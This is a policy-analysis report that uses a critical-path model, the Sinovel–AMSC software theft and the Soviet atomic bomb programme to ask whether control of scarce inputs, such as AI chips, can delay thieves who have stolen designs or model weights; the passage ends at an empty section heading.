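# When control of production inputs kept thieves from using stolen designs, and whether AI chips could do the same

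## The question and a method for answering it

Industrial and military spies often steal designs, meaning the drawings, specifications, process recipes or software from which a competent team can learn how to make something. To make the product, the thief also needs materials, machines, components and skilled people, some of which are scarce. A government or company that controls a scarce input can sometimes prevent him from benefiting from the theft, or delay him for years. How well this works has varied widely across nuclear explosives, jet engines, computer chips and wind turbines. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because a thief can copy a model as a file but needs specialised chips to run it.

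Thieves have held some complete designs for years without making anything useful from them, but have profited from others within months. Soviet physicists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb years before they had enough plutonium to build one. The Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel was using software stolen from its American supplier, AMSC, within months of the theft.

One explanation is the era in which the thief lives. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares Imperial Germany, which built a battleship to match Britain's Dreadnought, with present-day China, which has struggled to bring its jet fighters up to American standards. It concludes that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. This disputes what the paper describes as the general assumption in international relations theory, that latecomers close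 the gap fairly easily by free riding on other countries' research. Another explanation is the thief's place in the world economy. According to The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020), the Soviets made serious efforts to steal Western and Japanese technology but often failed, while China's role in global supply chains and universities gives it access to technology that the Soviets struggled to find.

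Both accounts may well be right about the average theft, but they are not enough to determine whether a particular thief could use a stolen design. Rising complexity did not stop Sinovel, for example. Judging a particular case requires knowing which inputs the thief lacked and how long he needed to get them.

### Terms

In this report, a stolen design is information taken without the owner's consent and used for making a working product. It may be complete or fragmentary. A production chokepoint is an input that few can make or supply and that anyone would need to turn the design into a working product. Delay is how much later a thief gets the working product than he would have with free access to that input.

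A thief may lack an input because whoever controls the supply refuses to provide it (a withheld input), or because making it takes facilities, time and skill even when no one objects (a hard-to-make input). Both can cause long delays, but only withholding is a policy choice. If a material takes four years to produce and no one has any to sell, an embargo on it adds nothing to the delay, and a government would be wrong to credit its embargo with those four years.

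The two often occur together. A thief who is refused an input has to make it himself, which delays him for as long as that takes. If any competent workshop can copy the input in a month, withholding it delays him by a month.

### A critical-path model

Project managers' standard method for working out which shortage matters is to find the critical path. *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines this as the path of longest duration through a project's sequence of activities. The critical path determines the earliest date on which the project can finish. Activities elsewhere usually have some float, the amount of time by which they can slip before the finish date moves. A thief who shortens a task that is not on the critical path adds to its float but does not finish the project any sooner.

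The model that follows is this report's own, and it is deliberately crude. Suppose that a developer needs D years to design a product and P years to obtain or make the scarce input, and can do both at once. The product takes max(D, P) years, meaning whichever number is larger. A theft cuts the design time from D to d, so that the thief needs max(d, P) years. The theft has saved him:

max(D, P) − max(d, P)

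If D = 4 and d = 1, the theft removes three years of design work, but the total time it saves depends on P.

| Years to obtain the input (P) | Years to product without the theft | Years to product with the theft | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

With P = 4, the theft saves no time. The thief has the design after one year, then waits three more for the input. By the time it arrives, he could have finished a design of his own. With P = 2, he waits only one year and comes out two years ahead. The time saved depends on how long P is relative to D. If the design took ten years to develop instead of four, a thief facing P = 4 would come out six years ahead.

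This assumes that the two tasks run in parallel. Sometimes work on the input has to wait for the design. A factory, for instance, cannot cut dies for a part until the part's shape is settled. The total time is then D + P without the theft and d + P with it, so the theft always saves D − d. In the example that is three years, even if the input takes twenty. The thief still waits twenty years for the input, but an honest developer would wait just as long and start three years later.

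Many projects presumably fall in between. If work on the input can begin once half the design is ready, then with P = 4 the product takes six years without the theft and four and a half with it. The theft saves a year and a half, whereas it saved nothing when the two tasks ran fully in parallel. A claim that a slow input made a theft useless therefore needs evidence that work on the input did not depend on the design.

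The model also gives the delay that a refusal causes. Suppose a willing supplier would deliver the input in half a year, and the thief would need four years to make it himself. With d = 1 and the tasks again done side by side, the thief would have the product after one year with the supplier's help and after four years without it, a delay of three years. A developer who bought the input freely and spent four years on his own design would also finish after four years, so the refusal exactly cancels the time the thief saved by stealing the design.

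Nobody knows P precisely in advance, and using an average can mislead. If P is equally likely to be two years or six, the theft looks worthless at the average of four, but it saves two years in one case and none in the other, or one year on average. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* accounts for this kind of uncertainty by treating a nuclear-weapons project as a network of tasks with random durations. A proliferator tries to finish soon while an opponent delays some of the tasks, using either a fixed plan or one that he revises as he learns more. An earlier study, *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009), looked for the actions that would most delay a first small batch of fission weapons when the opponent's resources are limited. Both works study how to lengthen a project, whereas the model above estimates how much a theft shortens one.

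Design work is spread unevenly across a project, which a single number for design time doesn't show. Gilli and Gilli, writing in The Washington Post, reported that engineers on the F-117 Nighthawk, an American stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10 percent of the work accounted for 40 percent of the project's cost. Gilli and Gilli argued that information on how to produce one particular material might be decisive for a country already in those final stages. By the same reasoning, a thief who has nine-tenths of the drawings may still have much more than a tenth of the work left.

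### The checks

Seven checks put values on the model or correct for what it leaves out.

1. What the thief took. A complete, usable design makes d small. A fragment may leave it close to D.
2. How slow the input is. This means comparing P with D, and finding out whether the two tasks could run side by side.
3. What other routes to the input exist. P is the time by the quickest route open to the thief, which need not be the one that the owner of the design used.
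4. What skills are missing. Tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and contact with skilled people and that documents do not carry, can lengthen both d and P.
5. Whether the design will age. A thief who gets the input at last may find that he can now make something nobody wants.
6. Who can withhold the input. Some firm, government or group of governments must be able to refuse the thief, and willing to bear the cost of refusing.
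7. How long denial lasts. Refusal gives the thief a reason to make the input at home or buy it through intermediaries, so its effect is usually a number of years.

Asking the questions in this order saves effort. There is little point in asking who could withhold an input if lacking it would not hold up production, or how long an embargo would last if the thief could get around it from the start.

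### The limits of historical cases

The claim that a missing input delayed a thief by three years depends on how long the same thief would have taken with the same design and free access to the input, which nobody observed. Fearon (1991) argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that where experiments are impossible, there are only two ways to test such a claim. An analyst can imagine the case without the supposed cause, but must then explain how he knows what would have happened. Or he can look for similar real cases where the cause was absent, but these may differ in some other way that also affected the outcome. For example, a thief who got the input quickly may also have had better engineers.

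*What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) gives less reason to worry about relying on an imagined race. It argues that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both depend on the quality of their assumptions, the logic that links cause to outcome and the fit with the evidence. That seems right, and it suggests stating the assumed dates for the race without the theft so that a reader can dispute them. This is close to Fearon's advice to make counterfactual arguments explicit.

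Estimates of that race are rare. The best-documented one concerns East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service kept a database of what its sources gathered abroad. According to BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, an account of research from the Barcelona School of Economics, the database held 189,725 dated items for 1970 to 1989. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the flow of this information to explain changes in the productivity gap between West and East German industries. They estimated that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German total factor productivity, which measures output per combined unit of labour and capital, would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Relatively few high-quality items produced most of the gain, which was particularly large in industries already close to the West German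 frontier. That pattern is consistent with stolen information helping most where the thief already has most of the plant and skill, though an estimate for whole industries does not show which input any one factory lacked.

The choice of cases can also distort the answer. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) illustrates this with a claim from development economics. Scholars had studied five fast-growing countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all of them repressed or co-opted organised labour, and concluded that this helped growth. Among East Asian countries, Geddes found that labour repression did go with growth and statistically accounted for 56 percent of the variation in it. But governments had repressed labour just as often where economies stagnated. In a larger sample of developing countries that included slow growers,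 repression accounted for only 7 percent of the variation, and the relationship turned slightly negative.

The same mistake is easy to make with theft. A historian who looks only at failed thefts may find a slow input behind every one, but will not learn how many successful thieves faced inputs just as slow. Adding successful thefts is not enough, because known thefts are not a random sample. A firm that steals a design but never builds anything puts no suspicious product on the market and leaves few records. Victims are also more likely to sue when they see a copy in use, so court files over-represent successful thefts. *Insights and Pitfalls* points out that selection bias in qualitative research gives even scholars who do not want to generalise reason to worry. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare rules for choosing cases and found that the rules differ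 greatly in how reliably they lead to valid conclusions about causes.

This report uses a handful of cases, each chosen as a hard test of one check. They can show that a chokepoint delayed a thief, by what steps and for about how long, but not what share of thefts chokepoints defeat.

### Model weights and the chips that run them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters that represent the model's knowledge. The weights and the code to run them make up a working model. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for Congress, distinguishes inference from training, which is often the most computationally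 demanding part of building a model. Both usually run on AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models and usable for any model that fits their memory and software. The most familiar are graphics processing units (GPUs); Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model, whereas anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own hardware. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. According to Reuters journalist Alexandra Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many instances of distillation by Chinese companies, but few thefts of weights are publicly known. The article covers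 letters in which Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, warned the heads of five AI companies that Chinese theft of an advanced model's weights could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click.

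## Establishing what was stolen: Sinovel and AMSC

The first thing to check is whether the thief has a design, which he still has to turn into a product, or something ready to run, such as a computer program, which he only has to load onto a suitable machine. Fujian Jinhua, a chip maker that US prosecutors accused of stealing memory-chip technology, needed a factory full of equipment to use it. Sinovel stole wind turbine software when it had already built and sold many turbines that could run it, and was still servicing them.

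### Sinovel's dependence on AMSC

Sinovel started in 2006 and within four years was the world's second-largest wind turbine maker, according to *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies* (Riley and Vance, 2012). Chinese manufacturers had the capital and cheap labour to build a turbine's steel structure, but lacked the electronics to run it. Sinovel bought those from American Superconductor, now AMSC, which had acquired the Austrian turbine-design firm Windtec in 2007. AMSC depended just as heavily on Sinovel, which provided 68 percent of AMSC's revenue in the year to March 2011, according to its annual report to US regulators (American Superconductor, *Form 10-K*, 2011).

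AMSC's software ran on two main pieces of hardware. One was a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer at the base of the turbine tower. The other was a power module in the nacelle, the housing at the top. Josh Mayers, the FBI agent in charge of the case, told the Center for Anti-Counterfeiting and Product Protection (2021) that the two exchange signals within milliseconds to keep the turbine running and send its electricity to the grid.

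Low-voltage ride-through (LVRT), a function that mattered especially in 2011, keeps a turbine running when the grid's voltage dips briefly, for instance because a tree has fallen on a transmission line. Many Chinese turbines shut down during such dips, and in April 2011 the sudden shutdown of 1,346 turbines disrupted the grid in two provinces. China was planning to make owners add LVRT to existing turbines, so Sinovel needed an upgrade for the turbines it had already sold. All of its existing 1.5-megawatt turbines used AMSC electronics, and AMSC thought this gave it some leverage.

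Sinovel also had reason to want a cheaper supplier. China had more than 80 turbine makers in a market that analysts believed could support about ten. The price of a 1.5-megawatt turbine had fallen by about 40 percent, while Sinovel's contracts with AMSC kept the price of the electronics steady. Riley and Vance reported that AMSC's products rose from about 12 percent of a Sinovel turbine's cost in 2008 to 18 percent by 2011.

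### The theft

AMSC expected that someone might try to copy its software, so it kept the source code, the human-readable text that engineers turn into a working program, out of China. The code for its turbine controls was on a server in Klagenfurt, Austria, that outsiders could not reach through the internet. AMSC also encrypted the software in the components it sold. GBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018) says AMSC was fairly sure that nobody at Sinovel could have cracked the encryption.

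In late summer or early autumn 2010, Windtec engineers checking Sinovel turbines in the Gobi Desert found one running altered software. AMSC suspected Sinovel but did not want to offend its largest customer. According to Mayers, it responded by adding encryption and a time limit that would shut off the software in turbines already standing if Sinovel stopped paying.

Sinovel got around this by recruiting Dejan Karabasevic, the head of automation engineering at Windtec. Green Building Advisor's *A Chinese Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets* quotes several dated acts from the US indictment. On 26 February 2011, a Sinovel manager sent Karabasevic a six-year contract worth about $1.7 million, which roughly doubled his annual pay. On 7 March, Karabasevic secretly copied the source code for the PM3000, AMSC's power converter, from a company computer in Wisconsin. He resigned that month,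 told colleagues he was going on holiday, and went to Beijing. Sinovel gave him an apartment there and a test bench that reproduced the turbine's controller and power module.

On 31 March Sinovel refused a shipment worth about $65.2 million. It had also left about $62.0 million of AMSC's bills unpaid, excluding value-added tax. Prosecutors later put the debt at more than $100 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin with Theft of AMSC Trade Secrets*, Sinovel had signed contracts to buy more than $700 million in future products and services.

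Karabasevic told Austrian police that he worked on the code for five days from 10 May, then went to a wind farm with three Sinovel employees to test it. On 2 June, 87 days after the download, a Sinovel manager reported a successful voltage-dip test on 21 turbines.

AMSC discovered the theft that same month. Its technicians had been testing new control software on a turbine in the Gobi Desert. The software should have shut the turbine down weeks earlier, but the blades were still turning. The technicians copied the program and sent it to Klagenfurt, where engineers concluded it was a stolen version of their own software and that Sinovel had access to the source code.

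AMSC, which was seeking damages, claimed in a Beijing lawsuit that more than 1,000 Sinovel turbines were running the stolen code by July. Evidence from the United States is stronger, though it covers only four turbines. FBI agents copied the software from Sinovel turbines in Massachusetts and compared it with AMSC's licensed version and with files from the Beijing apartment. Mayers said the comparison showed the turbines were running the version that Karabasevic had stolen and modified.

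### What Sinovel took and what it already had

Accounts differ on how much source code reached Sinovel. In 2011 AMSC believed that Karabasevic had handed over parts of the source code for the 1.5-megawatt turbine's controls, but only a compiled program for the PM3000. US prosecutors later charged all four defendants with stealing the PM3000 source code. Both accounts could be right if Karabasevic copied the source code but gave Sinovel only the program he made from it. But PI Magazine Asia's *Sinovel Indicted for Stealing Trade Secrets* reports messages in which he told two Sinovel managers that he had transferred the "full code". He also told them that they could separate from AMSC if they managed to adapt it.

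Whether the thieves had the source code or only the compiled program affects how long the stolen software would remain useful. A compiled program runs immediately on the hardware it was built for but is difficult to change. With the source code, engineers can fix faults, remove protections and adapt the program to other hardware. Source code is somewhat like a design, but turning it into a working program takes a computer and a competent engineer rather than a factory.

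The turbines Sinovel had sold already contained the controllers and converters that the software needed. Wind farm operators owned the turbines, but Sinovel serviced them and could load new software onto them. AMSC had sold Sinovel most of that hardware and could not take it back. In March, Sinovel had told AMSC that it had too many components in stock.

Sinovel would eventually need more power converters for new turbines, and it had begun arranging a supply before the theft. In 2010 its president, Han Junliang, helped set up Dalian Guotong Electric and became its chairman, and Sinovel took a 20 percent stake. In July 2011 AMSC investigators opened a Sinovel turbine and found that a nearly identical Guotong converter had replaced AMSC's. According to Riley and Vance, it was running a version of AMSC's control software that Sinovel had obtained the previous year and Sinovel's engineers had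 decrypted. Converters took skill to make, but companies other than AMSC could supply them. AMSC named ABB and several others as competitors in converters and turbine electronics.

The LVRT upgrade may have been an exception. In March 2011 AMSC told Sinovel that the custom version it wanted needed extra hardware and modified software, and offered the hardware at no extra cost if Sinovel accepted its scheduled deliveries. Sinovel refused, yet its test in June succeeded. It is unclear whether Sinovel obtained equivalent hardware elsewhere or managed without it.

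In the critical-path model, Sinovel needed about three months to turn the stolen material into a working product. For the turbines already standing, the time needed to obtain the input was roughly zero, so AMSC could not have delayed them by refusing to sell more hardware. The model measures only time, though, and Sinovel's main gain was probably money. AMSC was already offering to supply an LVRT upgrade in March, so stealing the software may not have got Sinovel the upgrade any sooner than buying it, but it did free Sinovel from an expensive supplier.

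Stolen code can escape a chokepoint, but the thief still needs hardware to run it on. If AMSC had been the only possible source of converters, Sinovel could have upgraded its existing turbines with the stolen code but would have had trouble equipping new ones. A thief with no such turbines would have had almost no use for the code.

### What the theft cost Sinovel

A thief who stops dealing with a supplier loses its updates and support. AMSC sent engineers to service customers' turbines and offered access to future improvements. It had also helped Sinovel design turbines of 3, 5 and 6 megawatts, and it did not believe that the source code for those had leaked. Sinovel's contract with Karabasevic, which ran until 2017, looks like an attempt to replace some of this expertise, but Austrian police arrested him in the summer of 2011, about four months after the download, when he returned to see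 his daughter.

It is hard to tell how much losing AMSC's support hurt Sinovel, which had its own engineers and at least some source code. Sinovel was also in trouble for other reasons, with $1.7 billion in unsold inventory and another $2 billion owed by customers at the end of 2010. A later decline in its business would therefore not by itself show that the stolen software was failing.

The damage to Sinovel's exports is clearer. Sinovel had been planning to sell more turbines abroad because it had too many for the Chinese market. Its first major international deal, with Mainstream Renewable Power in Ireland, stalled after AMSC made the theft public, and AMSC threatened to sue in any market where Sinovel sold turbines containing AMSC's code. Sinovel did install turbines in Massachusetts and sent engineers to maintain them. BloombergQuint's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade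 Secrets Case* quotes a court filing in which prosecutors said Sinovel "fled from the United States" in 2013 to avoid charges.

### Whether the law made up for the missing chokepoint

Legal action did not stop Sinovel from using the code. AMSC began suing in China on 13 September 2011. On 25 October, according to the indictment, Sinovel copied software made from the stolen source code into a turbine in Charlestown, Massachusetts.

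AMSC's four legal actions in China sought more than $1.2 billion. AMSC (2012) announced that it was appealing to the Supreme People's Court after a higher court in Hainan upheld the dismissal of the smallest case. Beijing police reviewed AMSC's evidence and declined to open a criminal investigation. An Austrian court sentenced Karabasevic to a year in jail and two years of probation, though Mayers remembered the punishment as nine months of nighttime detention, with release during the day to work.

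The American case took much longer. Prosecutors charged Sinovel in June 2013, then spent two years arguing over whether they had properly served legal papers on a foreign company. A federal jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud in January 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*.

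At sentencing that July, the court found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group for Theft of Trade Secrets* also cites trial evidence that AMSC lost almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce, and more than $1 billion in shareholder equity. Part of this harm presumably came from losing Sinovel, AMSC's main customer, and would have occurred even if Sinovel had switched to a lawful competitor.

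The court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the statutory maximum, although Green Building Advisor had reported before the sentence that fines could reach $4.8 billion. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million and other victims $850,000. *Sinovel to Pay More Than $50 Million in Trade-Secrets Case* (Caixin Global, 2018) reported that AMSC's second instalment, $25 million, was due by May 2019. It arrived early, as AMSC (2018) announced in December.

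The $57.5 million was about a tenth of the loss that the court found. It was also less than the $62.0 million in unpaid bills that AMSC had recorded in 2011, which did not include any damages for the theft. The settlement that AMSC (2018) described also gave Sinovel a non-exclusive licence to use some of AMSC's intellectual property in its doubly fed turbines, a common type, so Sinovel had lawful access to at least some of the technology seven years after the theft.

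Legal penalties were therefore a poor substitute for control of an input. They made foreign sales riskier and recovered some money for AMSC, but they did not stop Sinovel's turbines in China from running. They might have deterred a company that depended more on foreign customers.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can first check whether the stolen item is executable, meaning that a machine can run it as it stands. If it is, almost no design work remains, though the thief may have to remove encryption or a time limit. Karabasevic's inside knowledge helped with that, and a thief without an insider might need longer. If the item is source code, the assessor can estimate how long a competent engineer would take to build and test a working program from it.

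The next step is to establish exactly what hardware the stolen item runs on. The software that Sinovel stole was for particular controllers and converters in its 1.5-megawatt wind turbine. AI model weights, which are also ready to run, need a particular quantity of suitable chips and memory.

The last question is how many of those machines, if any, the thief has or can use. Karabasevic needed only one test bench to get the software working, but most of the software's value to Sinovel came from the turbines the company had already sold and still serviced. The assessor should also find out whether the thief can buy more machines from someone else, and whether the original supplier can still disable the ones it has sold.

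## Timing the input against the design: the Soviet atomic bomb

Sinovel already serviced the machines that its stolen software ran on, but the Soviet Union lacked the material for its stolen bomb design. When it obtained a description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, it had only a few micrograms of plutonium, made in a cyclotron, and very little uranium from which to make more. It tested a copy of the bomb in August 1949. Producing the plutonium may have taken those four years regardless of what the spies delivered, in which case the stolen design saved little time. But a Soviet team working alone might have needed even longer to design a bomb. The second check is to compare the time needed to produce the plutonium with the time needed to design a bomb independently.

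### Why the material takes years to make

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split further atoms. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to grow, so a bomb needs at least a critical mass of material, measured in kilograms. In 1941 Britain's MAUD committee, six physicists who studied whether a bomb was possible, put the critical mass at 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium. The historian David Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had reached a similar figure of 10 kilograms.

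Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form, or isotope, that a bomb can use. It behaves chemically like the rest, so a separation plant has to exploit a slight difference in mass. The Soviets chose gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through very fine filters again and again. Their first diffusion plant had 6,260 units connected in sequence.

Using plutonium avoids separating isotopes but requires a reactor, in which neutrons turn a little ordinary uranium into plutonium. Drawing on documents and memoirs that appeared in Russia after the Soviet collapse, Shamberg (2001) reports in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that plutonium made up only 0.01 percent of the uranium that left the Soviet reactor, so extracting each kilogram required dissolving about ten tons of highly radioactive metal. Each ton took 11.6 tons of nitric acid and 2,000 tons of cooling water. The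 Soviets first needed mines, a plant to make very pure uranium metal, and hundreds of tons of very pure graphite to slow the neutrons in the reactor, and in 1945 they had almost none of this.

### The two timelines

Soviet intelligence first heard about Anglo-American interest in an atomic bomb in September 1941, according to a US Energy Department history. The MAUD committee's report reached Moscow a month later, but nobody acted on it for about a year. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who came to lead it, began reading the stolen reports that autumn.

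The most valuable source on the bomb itself was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had settled in Britain. He moved to the United States in 1944 and joined Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He warned the Soviets that plutonium atoms sometimes split without being hit, which is a serious problem for bomb designers. The Soviets did not know this and had too little plutonium to measure it. According to Crime Library's *Klaus Fuchs*, he gave the main elements of the design to a courier in Santa Fe in June 1945. By October, Beria had a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb for his scientists to copy, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

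| Year | The bomb's design | The plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Kurchatov analyses 237 reports from the United States | Prospectors find no new uranium deposits |
| 1944 | Fuchs joins Los Alamos | Soviet chemists make their first kilogram of pure uranium metal |
| 1945 | Moscow receives the description of the plutonium bomb | Search teams find about 300 tons of uranium compounds in Germany |
| 1946 | The government gives the new weapons laboratory its tasks (June) | The first experimental reactor, F-1, starts (25 December) |
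| 1947 | The weapons laboratory begins research | Construction of the production reactor continues |
| 1948 | The government admits that components are late and sets a deadline of March 1949; designers settle the mass of plutonium (July) | The production reactor reaches full power (22 June) |
| 1949 | The bomb explodes (29 August) | The separation plant delivers its first product (February); a third plant finishes the plutonium parts (August) |

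The test came less than a month after the plutonium parts were ready, which suggests that plutonium production determined the test date. Breakdowns forced engineers to shut the production reactor for major repairs in January 1949, and they restarted it at the end of March. Holloway recalled a year-long shutdown, but these dates, which Shamberg took from Russian histories of the plant, fit better with plutonium arriving that summer. In April the metal plant produced its first piece of plutonium, which weighed 8.7 grams.

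The bomb design, however, still needed work after 1945. Kurchatov worried that the intelligence might have been fabricated to mislead him, so the weapons laboratory did many calculations and experiments to check it. Only he, Khariton and a few others knew that they were copying an American bomb. Everyone else received general instructions and had to justify each choice of component independently. The stolen description also had gaps. Shamberg writes that Soviet designers knew how the nuclear charge was built but not how to detonate it. Fuchs had been working on that problem, and according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*, the information he passed on included the difficulties of detonating a charge at many points. He may have described the problem without giving a complete solution.

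### How much time espionage saved

Estimates of the time saved are imprecise. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reported Holloway's view that stolen secrets cut months or even years from the Soviet programme. Shamberg cites several publications for an estimate of one year but gives no breakdown.

In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed that spies deserved more credit for the Soviet bomb than physicists did. Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, confirmed that the first one was a replica of the American bomb, and said that using a tested design was the only responsible choice when time mattered so much. But he and a colleague, Yurii Smirnov, also argued that documents are useless without scientists and industry able to use them. Holloway similarly points to the strength of Soviet physics before the war, and thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb without the intelligence,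 though more slowly.

Saving a year of design work does not necessarily produce a bomb a year sooner. In the critical-path model, the slower of two parallel tasks sets the finishing date. Bomb design and plutonium production ran largely in parallel, because a reactor can make plutonium before the bomb's design is settled. Design of the production reactor began in March 1946, three months before the weapons laboratory received its orders. Only the final shaping of the plutonium depended on the bomb design.

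Stalin made the bomb a crash programme on 20 August 1945, so the plutonium took four years. Suppose that the designers met their deadline of March 1949, after three and a half years, and that they would have needed a year longer without the stolen design. The theft then saved:

max(4.5, 4) − max(3.5, 4) = 0.5 years

If the designers finished only when the plutonium was ready, the theft saved the full year. It saved no time if they were ready by the summer of 1948, because a design made without stolen information would still have been ready in time for the plutonium. Such an early finish is hard to believe, since the designers settled the mass of the plutonium charge only in July 1948. The theft seems to have saved between six months and a year, if the estimate of a year's design work is right.

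This calculation leaves out what the spies passed on about making the material. Of the 237 reports that Kurchatov analysed in July 1943, 163 dealt with isotope separation, reactors or the chemistry of uranium, and only ten with building a bomb from uranium-235. Fuchs also handed over 13 papers and a long report on gaseous diffusion. The theft therefore shortened both the design work and the production of material. If the plutonium would have taken five years without this help, the saving becomes max(4.5, 5) − max(3.5, 4), or one year, because the plutonium takes longer than the design in both cases. No historian seems to have estimated the time saved on plutonium separately, so the theft could have saved more time than the estimates for the design suggest.

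There is reason to doubt it was much larger. The Soviets had 29 stolen reports on gaseous diffusion by 1943, then Fuchs's papers, and then the Smyth Report, an official American history that described the method publicly. They still had to develop filters with about a million pores per square centimetre and train people to run the plant. According to Holloway, they got no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Knowing which method worked spared them some dead ends, but construction took years.

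Comparison with the American timetable also shows that having a plutonium bomb design did not let the Soviets skip building reactors and chemical plants. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, started its first reactor on 2 December 1942 and tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945, about 31 months later. The Soviets, who had a description of that bomb before they started their first reactor, took 32 months between the same two steps. They were rebuilding a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, so without the intelligence they might well have been slower than the Americans.

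### The attempt to buy up the ore

The United States and Britain tried to block the process at its first step. In June 1944 they created the Combined Development Trust to secure uranium and thorium, another possible nuclear fuel, around the world. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, became its chairman. According to the encyclopaedia article *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, the Trust bought 1,560 tons of uranium oxide ore from the Belgian Congo in 1944, and Groves had deposited $37.5 million for the Trust by 1947.

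In a declassified letter of 3 December, Groves (1945) claimed control of 97 percent of the output of countries already producing uranium. For the large low-grade deposits that a country might develop in ten or more years if it ignored cost, he put the share of the Trust's group of nations at 35 percent, with the rest in Russia and Argentina. He did not expect the Soviets to use theirs "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", but he conceded that total control was impossible. Most later accounts go further and credit Groves with a near-monopoly. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, writes that the Trust held 97 percent of the world's known uranium, a figure that comes from this letter, and that this significantly hampered the Soviet project.

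Groves's forecasts of a Soviet bomb grew longer during the autumn of 1945. He estimated about ten years at a closed War Department meeting in September, told the House of Representatives in October that a foreign power would need 5 to 20 years, and told the Senate in November that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. He based these figures on the weakness of Soviet industry and his low opinion of Soviet engineers, while the control of ore stayed secret. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz came closer in 1946, when they predicted that it would take five years. An intelligence estimate of October 1946, quoted in a history published by the CIA, was also closer, with a date between 1950 and 1953.

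Gordin argues that Groves identified the right obstacles, including the ore shortage and the state of heavy industry, but did not allow for what Stalin could force a poor country to do. Groves also seems to have ignored the spies, although he knew more about Soviet espionage than the other forecasters did.

### Where the Soviets found uranium

At first, the Soviet Union did lack uranium. The wartime search had concentrated on Central Asia, where the known ores were poor and scattered. The secret police took over the mines in 1944 and put prisoners to work in them, but in the spring of 1945 they could count only 430 tons of available ore, some of it brought down from the Pamir Mountains on donkeys (Mellor 2021, *Soviet uranium boosters*). Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide that May, but its first reactor would need about 46 tons of purified uranium.

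The Soviet Union made up the shortfall with uranium from Germany's stocks. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, searched for a shipment that a German company had hidden in a town called Neustadt. About ten towns in the Soviet zone had that name, and in the last one they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide at a tannery. Another team found nearly 100 tons at a factory in Oranienburg that American aircraft had bombed. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, puts the total haul at about 300 tons of oxide and other compounds. American troops had removed another 1,000 tons from territory that was about to become part of the Soviet zone.

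In a December 1945 letter, Groves assumed that 100 tons of uranium and thorium was the smallest practical working stock for an atomic project. The Soviets had already found roughly three times that amount.

New mines followed. In 1946 Soviet prospectors discovered large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany. Moscow also demanded help from the new pro-Soviet governments of Eastern Europe, as Ichikawa (2021), in *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days*, describes. The annual supply, in tons of uranium, grew quickly according to the figures in Shamberg:

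| Year | Soviet Central Asia | Eastern Europe, including East Germany | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 66.0 | 209.0 | 275.0 |
| 1948 | 135.7 | 446.9 | 582.6 |
| 1949 | 200.3 | 978.5 | 1,178.8 |
| 1950 | 258.1 | 1,623.2 | 1,881.3 |

Groves was right that Soviet ore was poor. In 1947 the Central Asian mines processed about 2,700 tons of ore for each ton of uranium. He had also said the Soviets could use such ore only if they ignored the cost, which they did. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the project. About half were mining or prospecting for uranium, 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe.

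### Separating the ore shortage from the building of plants

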